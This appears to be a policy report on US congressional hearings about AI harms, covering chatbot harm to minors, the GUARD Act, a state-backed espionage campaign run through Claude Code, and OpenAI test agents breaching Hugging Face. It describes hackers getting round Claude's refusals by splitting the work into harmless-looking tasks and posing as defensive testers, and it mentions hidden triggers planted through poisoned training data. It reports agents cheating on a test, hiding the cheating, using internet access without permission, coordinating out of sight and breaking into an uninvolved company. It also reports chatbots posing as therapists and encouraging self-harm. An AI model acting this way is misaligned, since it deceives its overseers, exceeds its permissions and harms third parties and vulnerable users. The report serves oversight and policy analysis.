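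The committee held another AI hearing on 16 April 2026, about Chinese theft. Moolenaar (2026), in *Chairman Moolenaar's Opening Statement*, began with smuggled chips, including a case worth $2.5 billion. Khanna had replaced Krishnamoorthi as ranking member. The House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses* (2026) lists what the party's members raised, and nothing on the list concerns AI escaping human control. Khanna wanted stronger safety rules and a better-funded testing centre. André Carson of Indiana asked whether China would take the same precautions as Anthropic if it built a model as powerful as Mythos, which the company had withheld from the public because hackers could use it. Tokuda spoke about stolen technology and America giving up its role in bodies that oversee AI.

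Dunn's worry about hidden behaviour came up again, in a different form, in *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology* (Mahmood, 2026). Yusuf Mahmood, who worked at the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, warned that Chinese agents could corrupt the data on which American companies train their models. Researchers had planted a hidden trigger in models of moderate size with as few as 250 malicious documents. Mahmood feared a model that secretly served Beijing, whereas Tokuda had asked about AI that no one controlled.

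The two fears share some remedies, since a government laboratory that can find a planted trigger is also better placed to find a model that misbehaves on its own. Mahmood wanted Congress to give the testing centre $50 million to $100 million a year. The centre had received $30 million in total since 2023 and had 20 to 30 full-time staff. This suggests that Congress had done little to meet the one-year goal Clark had given Khanna.

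Concern about losing control seems to have lasted longer among individual members than on the committee's agenda. On the day of the April hearing, a different House subcommittee held a quieter roundtable on AI. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Min, describes how the discussion turned existential as each member shared their fears. John McGuire, a Virginia Republican, worried that an AI system might decide on moral grounds to stop American forces from taking lethal action.

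## Hearings and investigations on chatbot harm to minors

On 16 September 2025, three parents told a Senate Judiciary subcommittee about harm they believed AI chatbots had done to their children. Most earlier witnesses on frontier AI had described dangers they expected in the future. Josh Hawley chaired the hearing, and Dick Durbin was the ranking Democrat. Lima-Strong (2025), in *US Senate Hearing On ‘Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots’*, called it Congress's first major hearing on chatbot safety. Within eight months, the full Judiciary Committee had approved a bill on the subject with no votes against.

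### Hawley's investigation of Meta

Two members of the subcommittee, Marsha Blackburn and Richard Blumenthal, had already written to Meta in April 2025 to ask about a Wall Street Journal report that its chatbots held sexual conversations with minors. Blackburn said they got nothing useful back. A Meta spokesperson called the use described by the newspaper "so manufactured that it's not just fringe, it's hypothetical".

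That defence became hard to sustain on 14 August, when Reuters published parts of Meta's internal rules for its chatbots. The rules allowed them to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". Meta confirmed the document was genuine and withdrew some of the permissions.

Hawley opened an investigation the next day. In a letter to Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, Hawley (2025) told the company to preserve its records and hand over the relevant ones. His office said in *‘Kids Deserve Protection’* (2025) that the subcommittee would ask whether Meta's products enabled crimes against children and whether Meta had misled the public. Hawley set a deadline of 19 September and demanded a list of Meta's products and models, according to the law firm Mintz (2025). He also wanted documents showing the "decision trail" behind any change to the rules.

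The request for the decision trail was the best of these, because a company can truthfully describe its current rules without saying when or why it changed them. Meta's spokesperson did much the same, telling AFP that the company's policies "prohibit content that sexualizes children" (*Meta probed over AI chatbot talk with children*, 2025), which would be true even if Meta had rewritten them that week. In a separate letter of 19 August, Senator Schatz's office (2025) complained that nobody outside Meta knew what the revisions contained.

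On 18 September, a day before the deadline and two days after the hearing, Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg again, saying that recent testimony had widened the investigation. He also sent document requests to Character.AI, Google, OpenAI and Snap, according to his office's announcement, *Hawley Expands Investigation, Demands Documents from Big Tech on AI Chatbot Policies* (2025). There is no public sign of what the five companies produced, and the subcommittee does not seem to have published any findings.

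Hawley was in a stronger position to press his demands than the senators who wrote to OpenAI in 2024. Durbin could agree to a subpoena as the Judiciary Committee's ranking member, and he said at the hearing that he and Hawley were working on the problem together. Blackburn threatened Meta with a subpoena there, but the committee did not publicly announce one.

### What the parents said

All three parents testified under oath, and each was suing the company they blamed. The Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Examining the Harm of AI Chatbots* (2025), contains their accounts.

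Megan Garcia, a Florida lawyer, lost her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, to suicide in 2024. He had spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app where users chat with invented characters. Garcia said the chatbots engaged him in sexual role play and posed as licensed psychotherapists, and that when he confided suicidal thoughts, nothing in the app directed him to a person who could help. The company refused to let her see his last messages, saying they were its trade secrets.

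Matthew Raine's son Adam was 16 when he took his own life in April 2025. Adam had started using ChatGPT for homework. Over about six months, Raine said, ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times, six times as often as Adam did. It also gave him a crisis line number several times, so the system had evidently detected the danger, but the conversations continued. When Adam considered leaving a sign that would make his family step in, ChatGPT urged him not to.

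The third parent, a Texas mother who testified as Jane Doe, has a teenage son with autism who survived. She said that Character.AI's chatbots encouraged him to harm himself, turned him against the family's church and told him that killing his parents would be an understandable response to limits on his screen time. He was living in a residential treatment centre. Doe had set up parental controls and screen limits, and her son had no social media accounts.

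Raine also accused OpenAI of compressing months of safety testing for GPT-4o, the model Adam used, into one week. Helen Toner had told senators about the same rushed launch a year earlier, when the concern was staff complaints. Neither had seen the testing, but Raine linked the launch to Adam's death and demanded that OpenAI either guarantee the product was safe or withdraw it.

### How strong the evidence was

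Senators could check much more of this testimony than of William Saunders's forecasts, because the conversations exist in writing. Hawley displayed some of them on posters. It is harder to establish whether the messages caused a death. Adolescents who confide in a chatbot may already be in distress, and the withdrawal from family life that all the parents described could be a cause of heavy use as well as a result. Nobody at the hearing argued the other side. Hawley had invited several companies, and had asked Zuckerberg personally to come or send someone, but no company appeared.

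Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, presented evidence independent of the lawsuits. His group and Stanford Medicine had opened test accounts posing as 14-year-olds. Even when the testers explicitly mentioned suicide, Meta AI offered appropriate help in only about one in five conversations. These staged conversations showed that Meta AI can fail to offer appropriate help, but not how often this happens with real teenagers. Torney said that after he shared the results, he heard from Meta's crisis communications team but never from its safety staff.

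Torney's tests were also the hearing's main evidence about Meta's chatbots, since none of the three families was suing Meta. Hawley made this less clear when he read Meta's leaked rules to Garcia and Doe and asked whether the same thing had happened to their sons. He conceded that it was a different company but called it "the same policy".

Other details changed as senators repeated them. Doe first testified that Character.AI relied on a contract capping its liability at $100. Hawley asked whether the company had "offered" her $100, and she agreed. Blackburn then also described it as an offer. Torney told Durbin that three in four children "have used" AI companions, a figure that includes anyone who tried one once. Two days later, Hawley wrote to Zuckerberg that more than 70% of American children "are now using AI chatbots". Neither change weakens the case much, but a company's lawyer would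 raise them first.

The other expert, Mitch Prinstein of the American Psychological Association, said the chatbots might behave this way because their makers train them on the whole internet, including forums that encourage self-harm, and design them to agree with users and keep them talking. He had testified to the same committee about social media in 2023 and had seen little federal action since.

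Chris Coons, who had not attended the hearing, asked in writing what stops outsiders from testing chatbots. Torney (2025), in *Questions for the Record for Robbie Torney, Common Sense Media*, answered that the platforms' terms of service leave researchers unsure whether they are breaking the rules. Outside testers of frontier models have a similar problem.

### What the companies changed, and when

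| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 14 August 2025 | Reuters publishes Meta's rules, some of which Meta has withdrawn |
| 2 September 2025 | OpenAI promises parental controls within a month |
| 11 September 2025 | The Federal Trade Commission opens an inquiry into seven chatbot providers |
| 16 September 2025 | The hearing takes place, and OpenAI announces plans to estimate users' ages |
| 29 September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls |
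| 13 October 2025 | California's governor signs a law on companion chatbots |
| 28 October 2025 | Hawley introduces the GUARD Act |
| 29 October 2025 | Character.AI says it will end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November |

Journalists and lawsuits produced the first changes. Meta acted when Reuters asked about its rules. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI conceded that its safeguards had weaknesses. It also promised to improve them over the next 120 days.

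On the morning of the hearing, Sam Altman published a post saying that OpenAI would try to identify users under 18, keep ChatGPT from discussing suicide with them, and attempt to reach the parents of any who seemed suicidal. Hawley held up a copy and remarked on the coincidence. The hearing may have influenced the timing of the post, but the parental controls that OpenAI released on 29 September fulfilled a promise it had made two weeks before the hearing.

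Character.AI made the biggest change, a day after Hawley introduced a bill that would have required something similar. The bill is a plausible cause, but the company also faced the federal inquiry and lawsuits from several families, one of them filed on the day of the hearing.

The day before the hearing, Tech Policy Press (2025) reported that the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, had asked the companies how they build, test, safeguard and make money from their chatbots. The commission can order companies to answer such questions, so its inquiry had a legal force that Hawley's letters lacked.

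States were also legislating. California's legislature had passed SB 243 in the week before the hearing. The law requires companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with suicidal users and lets people sue over violations. By August 2026 state legislators had introduced nearly 100 bills on chatbot safety, according to Ambrose (2026), in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. McQue (2026), in *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws*, found that technology companies were helping draft the rules and trying to word them so that some of their main products would be exempt.

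### The GUARD Act

The Alabama Republican Katie Britt asked each witness to name the one thing that companies or Congress should do. Their answers nearly outlined the bill that followed. Garcia and Torney wanted companies to verify ages and keep minors away from companion chatbots. Prinstein wanted frequent reminders that a chatbot is not human, and a ban on chatbots calling themselves therapists.

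Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *GUARD Act* (2025) six weeks later. By the time the committee sent it to the full Senate, the bill had 20 sponsors, 13 Democrats and seven Republicans. Of the seven senators who had attended the hearing, all but Amy Klobuchar were sponsors.

The original text would have made every chatbot user open an account and prove their age. The committee's version limits this requirement to AI companions, which minors could not use. Every chatbot would have to disclose at the start of each conversation that it is an AI system, and none could claim to be a licensed professional.

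The bill also creates two criminal offences. The first applies to companies that offer the public a chatbot while knowing, or recklessly ignoring, that it engages minors in sexually explicit conduct. The second covers chatbots that solicit, induce or coerce minors to harm themselves or to commit violence. The committee raised the maximum fine for each offence from $100,000 to $250,000. It also narrowed the second offence, which had originally protected adults as well, although Raine had told Britt that he would not want a 20-year-old spoken to as his son was.

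The GUARD Act omits two of the main measures people asked for at the hearing. Doe and Garcia wanted companies to test products before release, but the bill requires no testing. Hawley said the first reform should be letting victims sue, but the bill leaves enforcement to the attorney general and the states. Durbin's separate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would let people sue over harm from AI systems.

The bill would clearly have barred Garcia's and Doe's sons from Character.AI's companions, but Adam Raine's case is less clear because he was using a general assistant. The committee's text defines a companion partly by its behavior, including whether it simulates a sustained relationship and "engages in interactions involving emotional disclosures from the user". ChatGPT's conversations with Adam seem to fit that definition. But then almost any capable chatbot could become a companion once a user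 starts to confide in it, and its maker might have to check everyone's age to be safe. The committee may therefore have narrowed the bill less than it appears.

### Free speech, privacy and age checks

Civil liberties and privacy groups also complained of overly broad language, The Record reported in *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Hawley replied at the markup that the bill was "very modest" and did not ban chatbots, according to Duball in *US Senate Judiciary tees up AI chatbot, companion safety debate*. The bill does not ban chatbots in general, but it would bar minors, including 17-year-olds, from using companion chatbots.

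Character.AI had argued in Garcia's lawsuit that the First Amendment protects its chatbots' output, but the court had so far rejected that argument. Blumenthal told the hearing that AI is a product, like a toaster or a car, and that holding a maker responsible for a defect is not censorship. Prinstein similarly attributed the problem to features that keep children talking and persuade them that the chatbot is human, rather than to content.

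The product argument works well for a chatbot that falsely claims to be a psychologist but less well for the age check, because adults who will not prove their age would lose access to lawful conversation. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, which helps Hawley, but conversations with companions cover far more than pornography. The drafters evidently expected a court challenge. The bill's findings call protecting children from companions a "compelling governmental interest", the phrase courts use when testing restrictions on speech, and the committee added a clause to preserve the rest of the law if a court strikes down part of it.

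The privacy objection is that companies would collect identity documents from millions of adults. In response, the bill limits what data they may collect and forbids them to share or sell it. The committee's version also accepts age information from a bank, an app store or a phone's operating system, so a chatbot company might never see a passport. But companies must still recheck accounts periodically, which gives them a reason to keep the data or ask for it repeatedly.

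Ambrose, writing for a technology policy think tank, thinks age verification and blanket bans failed on social media and would cut children off from useful tools. Ambrose prefers transparency, parental controls and safeguards aimed at documented harms. Doe's testimony is the best reply, since she had used parental controls and her son got round them. Torney's figures also weaken the case for parental controls, because only 37% of parents knew their children were using AI, and parents can't supervise use they don't know about. Better controls built into the chatbot might still have helped some families.

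### A unanimous committee and no law

The Judiciary Committee approved the GUARD Act on 30 April 2026 while bereaved parents watched, according to *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026), from Hawley's office. The vote was 22 to 0. In *Hawley champions GUARD Act*, Hawley told Fox News that the committee had overcome a "vociferous last-minute lobbying campaign by industry". The bill went onto the Senate calendar on 11 May and does not seem to have had a floor vote by December.

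Congress was interested in the issue but had too many competing bills. Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz and Democrat Brian Schatz wrote the CHATBOT Act, which relies on family accounts and requires no age verification. Mitchell (2026) noted in the Daily Signal article *Hawley’s AI Chatbot Bill Expected to Pass Committee* that it would also override conflicting state laws, whereas Hawley's GUARD Act leaves equally strong or stronger ones in place. Cruz also sits on the Judiciary Committee, so he evidently voted for Hawley's bill while promoting his own.

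The Senate Commerce Committee approved Cruz and Schatz's CHATBOT Act by voice vote in August 2026. The committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online Safety Legislation* lists three other children's bills approved that day, including one on AI toys, a danger Prinstein had raised at the hearing. The CHATBOT Act was the milder approach, but Mullin (2026) still opposed it on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *The CHATBOT Act Forces One Parenting Model On Every Family*.

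The House had passed its own package on children's online safety by a large margin on 29 June, according to PYMNTS's *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects* (2026). Several senators considered it "toothless", according to Law360's *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*. Durbin and Chuck Grassley had tried to attach child-safety measures to the annual defence bill, but Senate Democrats then blocked that bill over Iran. Axios' *The kids' online safety push gets more complicated* (2026) described a familiar pattern of wide interest but little agreement on a compromise.

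### Why chatbots moved faster than loss of control

Child safety legislation got further than legislation on loss of control, at least in committee. In mid-September 2026, more than four months after the unanimous vote on the GUARD Act, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported no timetable for a vote on any of three bills about AI's larger dangers. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) attributed the lack of consensus partly to President Trump's opposition to regulation.

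The victims were probably the main reason the committee agreed. Durbin said that families' stories had made a distant issue personal for senators of every political persuasion, and it is also harder to vote against a bill with the parents in the room. He said child safety was one of the few subjects that united the committee, and he had seen the same thing happen with social media.

A remedy for chatbot harm to minors was also easier to write. Blackburn pointed out that the law already keeps children out of strip clubs and liquor stores, so legislators only have to extend a familiar rule. No comparable rule exists for AI systems that resist correction, and experts disagree about what would work.

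Competition with China also mattered less in the hearings on chatbots. At the House hearing in June 2025, even members who worried about loss of control repeatedly stressed the need to win the AI race with China. Raine told Klobuchar, "I know America wants to be a leader in AI", but he asked whether the country needed AI companions for young people at all, and no senator argued that it did.

The GUARD Act would do almost nothing about frontier risk. The committee added a clause that bars the attorney general from using the act to regulate the development or general operation of AI systems beyond the bill's subject. Blumenthal had told the parents that their problem "demands action on its own as a separate issue" from the broader AI framework that he and Hawley had drafted. Separating the two probably helped the chatbot bill, but it also meant that the parents' support did not carry over to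 the broader framework.

However, there is little evidence that attention to chatbots displaced work on frontier risk. Both senators kept working on frontier risk, and in September 2026 they were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill, as Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*. The White House and much of the Republican Party opposed bills on loss of control, and would have done so even without the chatbot hearing.

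The hearing may have helped in two modest ways. When Klobuchar asked whether any witness thought Congress should stop states from regulating AI, none did. Grieving parents are persuasive opponents of such a ban, which could also threaten state laws on frontier AI. Hawley also extended the remedy he had favoured for the families, which was to make technology companies liable. At a hearing on 30 September 2026, he proposed applying it to attacks by the companies' AI agents, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026).

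## Questioning AI companies after a state-backed cyber-espionage campaign

Senators investigating chatbots relied on families and a leaked document because the companies did not take part. Anthropic, by contrast, published an account in November 2025 of how hackers had misused its product, and was willing to discuss the incident. But as a result, almost everything members of Congress knew about it came from Anthropic.

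### What Anthropic disclosed

Anthropic published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* on 13 November 2025. The company had noticed suspicious activity in mid-September and traced it to a group that it judged with high confidence to be sponsored by the Chinese state. The group had used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 targets, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. A spokesman for China's Foreign Ministry said that China does not support hacking.

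Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. The hackers chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six important points in each operation, for example to approve a break-in. They got Claude to help by splitting the job into tasks that looked harmless and telling it that it was testing a client's defences. Anthropic wrote in its full report that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made up data, so the hackers had to check its results.

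A day after publication, the company corrected its summary's claim that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. Claude had made thousands of requests in total, often several per second, so the original rate was at least a hundred times too high.

### Security researchers' doubts

Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, objected that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, CyberScoop reported. These indicators are technical traces of an attack, such as the addresses of the computers it came from. Without them, other organisations could not tell whether the same group had attacked them, according to the University of Melbourne's *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*. The US government had recently published such traces for another Chinese campaign. heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*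 quoted Daniel Card, who called the disclosure a "marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, who doubted that the attackers could get AI models to do what nobody else could.

Anthropic does not seem to have answered these critics directly. Its fullest defence is in the written testimony given to Congress a month later by Logan Graham, the head of its Frontier Red Team, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Graham gave three reasons for blaming China in the official record, the House Committee on Homeland Security's *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape* (2026). He said the group had hidden its connections behind a sophisticated network, its targets matched known Chinese ones, and its members kept Chinese working hours, including lunch breaks and national holidays. Working hours suggest where people are but not who employs them, so the other two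 reasons carry more weight.

Graham also said that Anthropic had taken steps to share the technical indicators with partners, including other AI companies. This partly answers Beaumont, but a smaller organisation that was not one of those partners still could not check its own systems.

The two sides were partly arguing about different things. Beaumont and Tentler doubted that the hackers had done anything new, and Graham agreed that they had used no new techniques. Anthropic's main claim was about labour. By its preliminary estimate, Claude did the work of a ten-person team with one human manager. That would matter even if every technique were decades old, because the number of skilled people has always limited how many targets a group can attack. But outsiders could not verify the estimate because only Anthropic could see how the hackers had used Claude. A congressional committee could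 have asked to see the evidence in private, or asked a government agency whether it agreed with the estimate.

### The invitation to Amodei and the hearing of December 2025

The House Committee on Homeland Security (2025) wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 26 November, asking him to testify on 17 December. Its Republican chair, Andrew Garbarino of New York, signed the letter with two Republican subcommittee chairs, Andy Ogles of Tennessee and Josh Brecheen of Oklahoma. They based their request on the committee's authority over government activities relating to homeland security. The committee also invited the chief executives of Google Cloud and of Quantum XChange, an encryption company, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Called to Testify in House on China-Backed Cyberattack* (2025).

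Four witnesses testified under oath, and only Eddy Zervigon of Quantum XChange attended in person. Graham represented Anthropic, and Royal Hansen, a vice-president for security engineering, represented Google. The fourth witness was Michael Coates, an investor and former head of security at Twitter.

Graham knew the technical side of the case well but was less useful to the committee on Anthropic's dealings with the government. Brecheen asked which part of the Department of Homeland Security deserved thanks for working with the company, and Graham could not name one. Dale Strong, an Alabama Republican, asked what the department and its cybersecurity agency, CISA, could see when hackers misuse AI tools, and Graham did not know. These were central questions for a committee that oversees the department, and its members left without knowing whom in the government Anthropic had told, or when.

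Of the eight members who asked questions, only two asked how Anthropic had caught the hackers. Morgan Luttrell, a Texas Republican, learned that automated systems had flagged the activity and people had then investigated. Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, asked why catching them had taken about two weeks. Graham explained that the hackers had hidden their location, divided the attack into innocent-looking pieces and lied to the model.

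Magaziner thought that any request to look for security weaknesses should set off an alarm. But security staff make such requests every day, so the alarm would mostly flag defenders. Asking how Anthropic checks who its customers are would have been more useful. Magaziner then asked whether the country needed baseline safety standards for commercial AI. Hansen described Google's voluntary framework, and Magaziner's time ran out before anyone addressed regulation.

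Nobody established how many of the targets were American. Magaziner called the campaign an attack "against our country", and Coates wrote that it had hit targets across the United States. Graham's written testimony mentions "foreign governments and global companies", and members did not ask about the difference between these descriptions.

Much of the session went to other subjects, including quantum computing, immigration and the electricity that data centres use. Democrats repeatedly attacked President Trump's decision to let Nvidia sell advanced H200 chips to China, and no witness defended it. Graham, whose company, Anthropic, favoured chip controls, argued that the hackers had used an American model because it was the best available, which allowed an American company to spot them and shut them out. If China could train equally good models, he said, such attacks would be much harder to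 detect. This is a good argument, although chip controls would also hold back Anthropic's Chinese competitors.

After the hearing, the committee could still have sent written questions on what it had not asked. It sent Graham only one, from the Virginia Democrat James Walkinshaw, about keeping AI safe in an era of quantum computing.

### Letters to federal agencies

Two senators had already asked better questions than most of those asked at the hearing. On 2 December, Hassan and Ernst (2025), a Democrat from New Hampshire and a Republican from Iowa, wrote to Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, who coordinates White House cybersecurity policy. They asked when Anthropic had notified the government, which agencies were investigating, whether the hackers had targeted American agencies or contractors, and whether his office knew of similar cases. Most of the answers would have been easy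 to check. The senators asked for a reply by 9 January 2026, but Cairncross's office does not seem to have published one.

More letters followed in 2026, after Anthropic restricted access to its Claude Mythos Preview model because of its hacking ability. One, from the U.S. House of Representatives, asked Cairncross to bring agencies and companies together to plan for the large number of software flaws that such models would uncover. Another, published by Senate Democrats, gave the Department of Homeland Security until 1 July to produce a plan for dealing with hackers who use frontier AI. It also complained that CISA had lacked a Senate-confirmed director throughout Trump's second term.

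Some senators wrote to the White House and several departments on 3 August with concerns about the government's own conduct (U.S. Senate, 2026). The administration had temporarily put Anthropic under export controls, and the senators accepted that it might have had real security concerns. But they objected to decisions that were "opaque, ad hoc, or unpredictable", CyberScoop reported, and said the administration had to keep Congress informed when it used powers that Congress had delegated.

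### The hearing of June 2026

Ogles's cybersecurity subcommittee held a second hearing on 4 June 2026, two days after Trump signed an executive order setting up a voluntary scheme for the government to see powerful new models before release. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) is a transcript of the hearing.

Congress does not seem to have held a hearing specifically on Mythos. The June session came closest, since members and witnesses discussed the model throughout, but Anthropic had no witness there. Ogles said the committee had also held briefings and roundtables with the leading AI companies, so members may have heard from Anthropic in private.

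Sandra Joyce, who runs Google's threat intelligence group, testified that her team had recently found the first evidence of criminals using AI to develop an attack on a previously unknown software flaw. The criminals had built their own software around an existing model, without using Mythos or anything similar, so restricting the newest models would not stop every attacker.

Chris Meserole represented the Frontier Model Forum, a nonprofit that Anthropic, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI support. He said that forecasts from more than a year earlier had predicted the new models' hacking abilities, so no one should have been surprised. His main worry was distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. Foreign companies could use it to copy an American model's skills without its safeguards. Meserole said the forum's members had discussed how to detect distillation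 but not how to counter it, for fear of breaking antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. Ogles asked the witnesses to send him proposals.

Jack Cable, a former CISA adviser, runs Corridor, a company that sells tools for making AI-written code more secure. He reported that Anthropic had used Mythos to find and disclose about 1,500 software flaws, of which only 6% had been fixed. Cable wanted Congress to fund a multibillion-dollar effort to rewrite important open-source software to eliminate whole classes of flaws.

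The fourth witness, Matthew Guariglia of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, worried more about the government. Intelligence agencies sometimes keep software flaws secret so they can exploit them for spying, and he warned that the executive order would not stop them from using early access to new models to find more of these flaws. He also feared that companies on good terms with the administration would get the best defensive tools while others went without.

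### Voluntary or compulsory vetting

Magaziner thought the country had been lucky that Anthropic warned the government and gave defenders a head start, because no law required it to and another company might sell a similar model to the highest bidder. He asked whether the government should make vetting compulsory. Cable preferred the voluntary scheme because he thought wide access to strong models helps defenders more than attackers. When Magaziner asked what would stop such a sale, Cable said that freely downloadable models were only a couple of months behind anyway.

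That reply shows why vetting can give defenders only a little time, but not why they should go without it. Magaziner said some of the world's largest financial institutions had told him that Mythos had found thousands of weaknesses they had not known about.

A stronger objection is that defenders work slowly. Magaziner believed the executive order allowed 30 days for vetting. In December, Coates had cited a Verizon report that found organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in the devices that connect their networks to the internet, and fully fixed only about 54% of those flaws. A 30-day head start would help a large bank but might end before a rural hospital had installed any updates. Vetting therefore needs to come with money and staff for smaller organisations, as Joyce suggested when she called for cybersecurity grants.

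The witnesses and members also did not settle how to handle open models. Ogles warned that foreign companies could strip the safeguards from copies of American models and release them to the world. He and Cable still wanted the United States to produce more open models, so that other countries would not come to depend on Chinese ones. Cable wanted these American models to have safeguards, but users can strip those too, and nobody asked him how to prevent that. Vince Fong, a California Republican, asked Meserole about a strategy for open models, and Meserole said the subject was outside the forum's work.

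### Misuse by people, and what it meant for the remedies

Both hearings treated AI mainly as a tool that bad people might use. This was accurate for the espionage campaign, since people had chosen the targets and approved the break-ins. Graham hinted at a wider problem when he said he feared models would one day do things too complicated for the best human experts to understand, but he was still talking about attackers.

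In June, Delia Ramirez, an Illinois Democrat, asked who would be responsible if an AI system protecting a city's water supply mistakenly shut the supply down. Guariglia said he did not know. This was the only exchange at either hearing about harm an AI system might cause without an attacker, and it concerned an unintended error. Six weeks later, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face without an attacker directing them.

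The focus on misuse made the company look like a victim or a helpful witness, and it led members towards remedies aimed at outsiders. Some of these would also help against AI that acts on its own, but others would not:

| Remedy | Against people who misuse AI | Against AI acting without an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping advanced chips from China | Makes it harder for China to build its own hacking models | Does nothing about American models |
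| Sharing information about attackers | Helps companies recognise the same group | Helps little unless companies also report what their own models do |
| Government testing before release | Shows what a model could do for an attacker | Helps if testers also study what the model does unasked |
| Fixing flaws in software | Leaves attackers fewer ways in | Leaves AI agents fewer ways in |

Members spent little time on the measures that matter most when no attacker is involved, such as confining AI agents during tests, keeping records of the agents' actions and making developers liable for damage. Ramirez, who came closest, wanted companies to prove their systems safe before release and praised an Illinois bill that would require outside audits of frontier developers' safety practices.

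### Whether public questioning discourages disclosure

Anthropic had no clear legal duty to publish its report. Publishing it exposed the company to accusations of a publicity stunt and a request that its chief executive testify under oath. A company that found a similar campaign and kept quiet would have faced neither, so other companies could reasonably conclude that it is safer to say nothing publicly, as OpenAI did after its 2023 security breach.

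The committee's letter commended Anthropic for disclosing the campaign, according to CyberScoop, and Ogles thanked the company at the hearing. Anthropic was able to send Graham in Amodei's place and to promote policies it favoured, including chip controls and a permanent government testing centre. It continued to publish reports on misuse, including one in September 2026 that covered more than 30 labelled groups or operations.

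This shows only that gentle questioning did not put off one company that already wanted a reputation for openness. The incident was also fairly easy for Anthropic to discuss, because a foreign government was responsible and Anthropic had caught it. A company whose own carelessness had caused the harm would have much more to lose, and members would probably be harsher. The executive branch may do more than Congress to deter companies from being frank, because a company that expects sudden export controls if it describes a model's abilities frankly has a strong reason to be vague.

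Congress could reduce the risk by asking every AI company the same questions, without going easy on those that come forward. Google had a witness at both hearings, but no member asked whether hackers had used its models in a similar campaign.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 doesn't require companies to share information about threats, but it shields them from liability when they do. At the time of the December hearing, the act was six weeks from expiring. Shri Thanedar, a Michigan Democrat, wanted to extend it for ten years, and Coates and Hansen supported a long extension.

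A duty to report serious incidents would do more, because it would also apply to companies that prefer to stay silent. In June 2026, according to Ramirez, CISA was still finishing its first mandatory rule on reporting cyberattacks. That rule concerns attacks on critical infrastructure, so it might not apply to an AI company whose model hackers use against someone else.

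## Investigating the 2026 breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had told them to. In *The OpenAI/Hugging Face Incident*, Covino, Mittelsteadt and O'Brien call it the first publicly disclosed and verified case of AI models compromising an uninvolved company from start to finish by themselves. The breach gave members of Congress who worried about loss of control an actual event to investigate, where before they had to argue from staged experiments and forecasts. A Senate subcommittee held a hearing on it ten weeks after OpenAI admitted responsibility.

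### From the first message to the breach

Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI models can do, told senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents in a test of their hacking skills. Roughly 1,200 joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the Hugging Face breach, as Liu reported in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (2026). The agents' larger aim was to cheat on the test, and they spent days trying to hide that they had done so. Painter called the breach "just an offshoot" of that effort.

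Stanciuc (2026) sets out OpenAI's timeline in *A Republican senator is now investigating OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident*. The first message appeared on the board on 12 May, and the agents gained internet access on 26 May. An internal team saw an agent using both without permission later that month, but OpenAI says it did not understand the implications at the time. OpenAI rebuilt the affected service and resumed the tests in July, and the agents quickly set up the board again. They got into Hugging Face between 10 and 12 July.

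Hugging Face announced on 16 July that an outsider had broken in, according to a letter from the Office of Representative Casar. OpenAI's security staff did not notice unusual activity until 19 July. They traced it to the breach the next day and told the public on 21 July. Casar adds that OpenAI's security systems had flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and 5 July, that testing continued both times, and that no agent alerted a human.

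A research model that OpenAI used only internally was mainly responsible for the breach. One popular remedy is to let the government examine models before release, as the scheme President Trump set up in June does. Such a scheme would probably have missed this model, because OpenAI was not about to release it.

### The first requests for information

Senator Mark Warner spoke to OpenAI employees after the announcement, according to the Office of Representative Lieu's *White House monitors OpenAI's rogue AI incident*. A week later, at a hearing on AI and telecommunications networks, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, cited the breach as the reason federal experts should lead the testing of frontier models.

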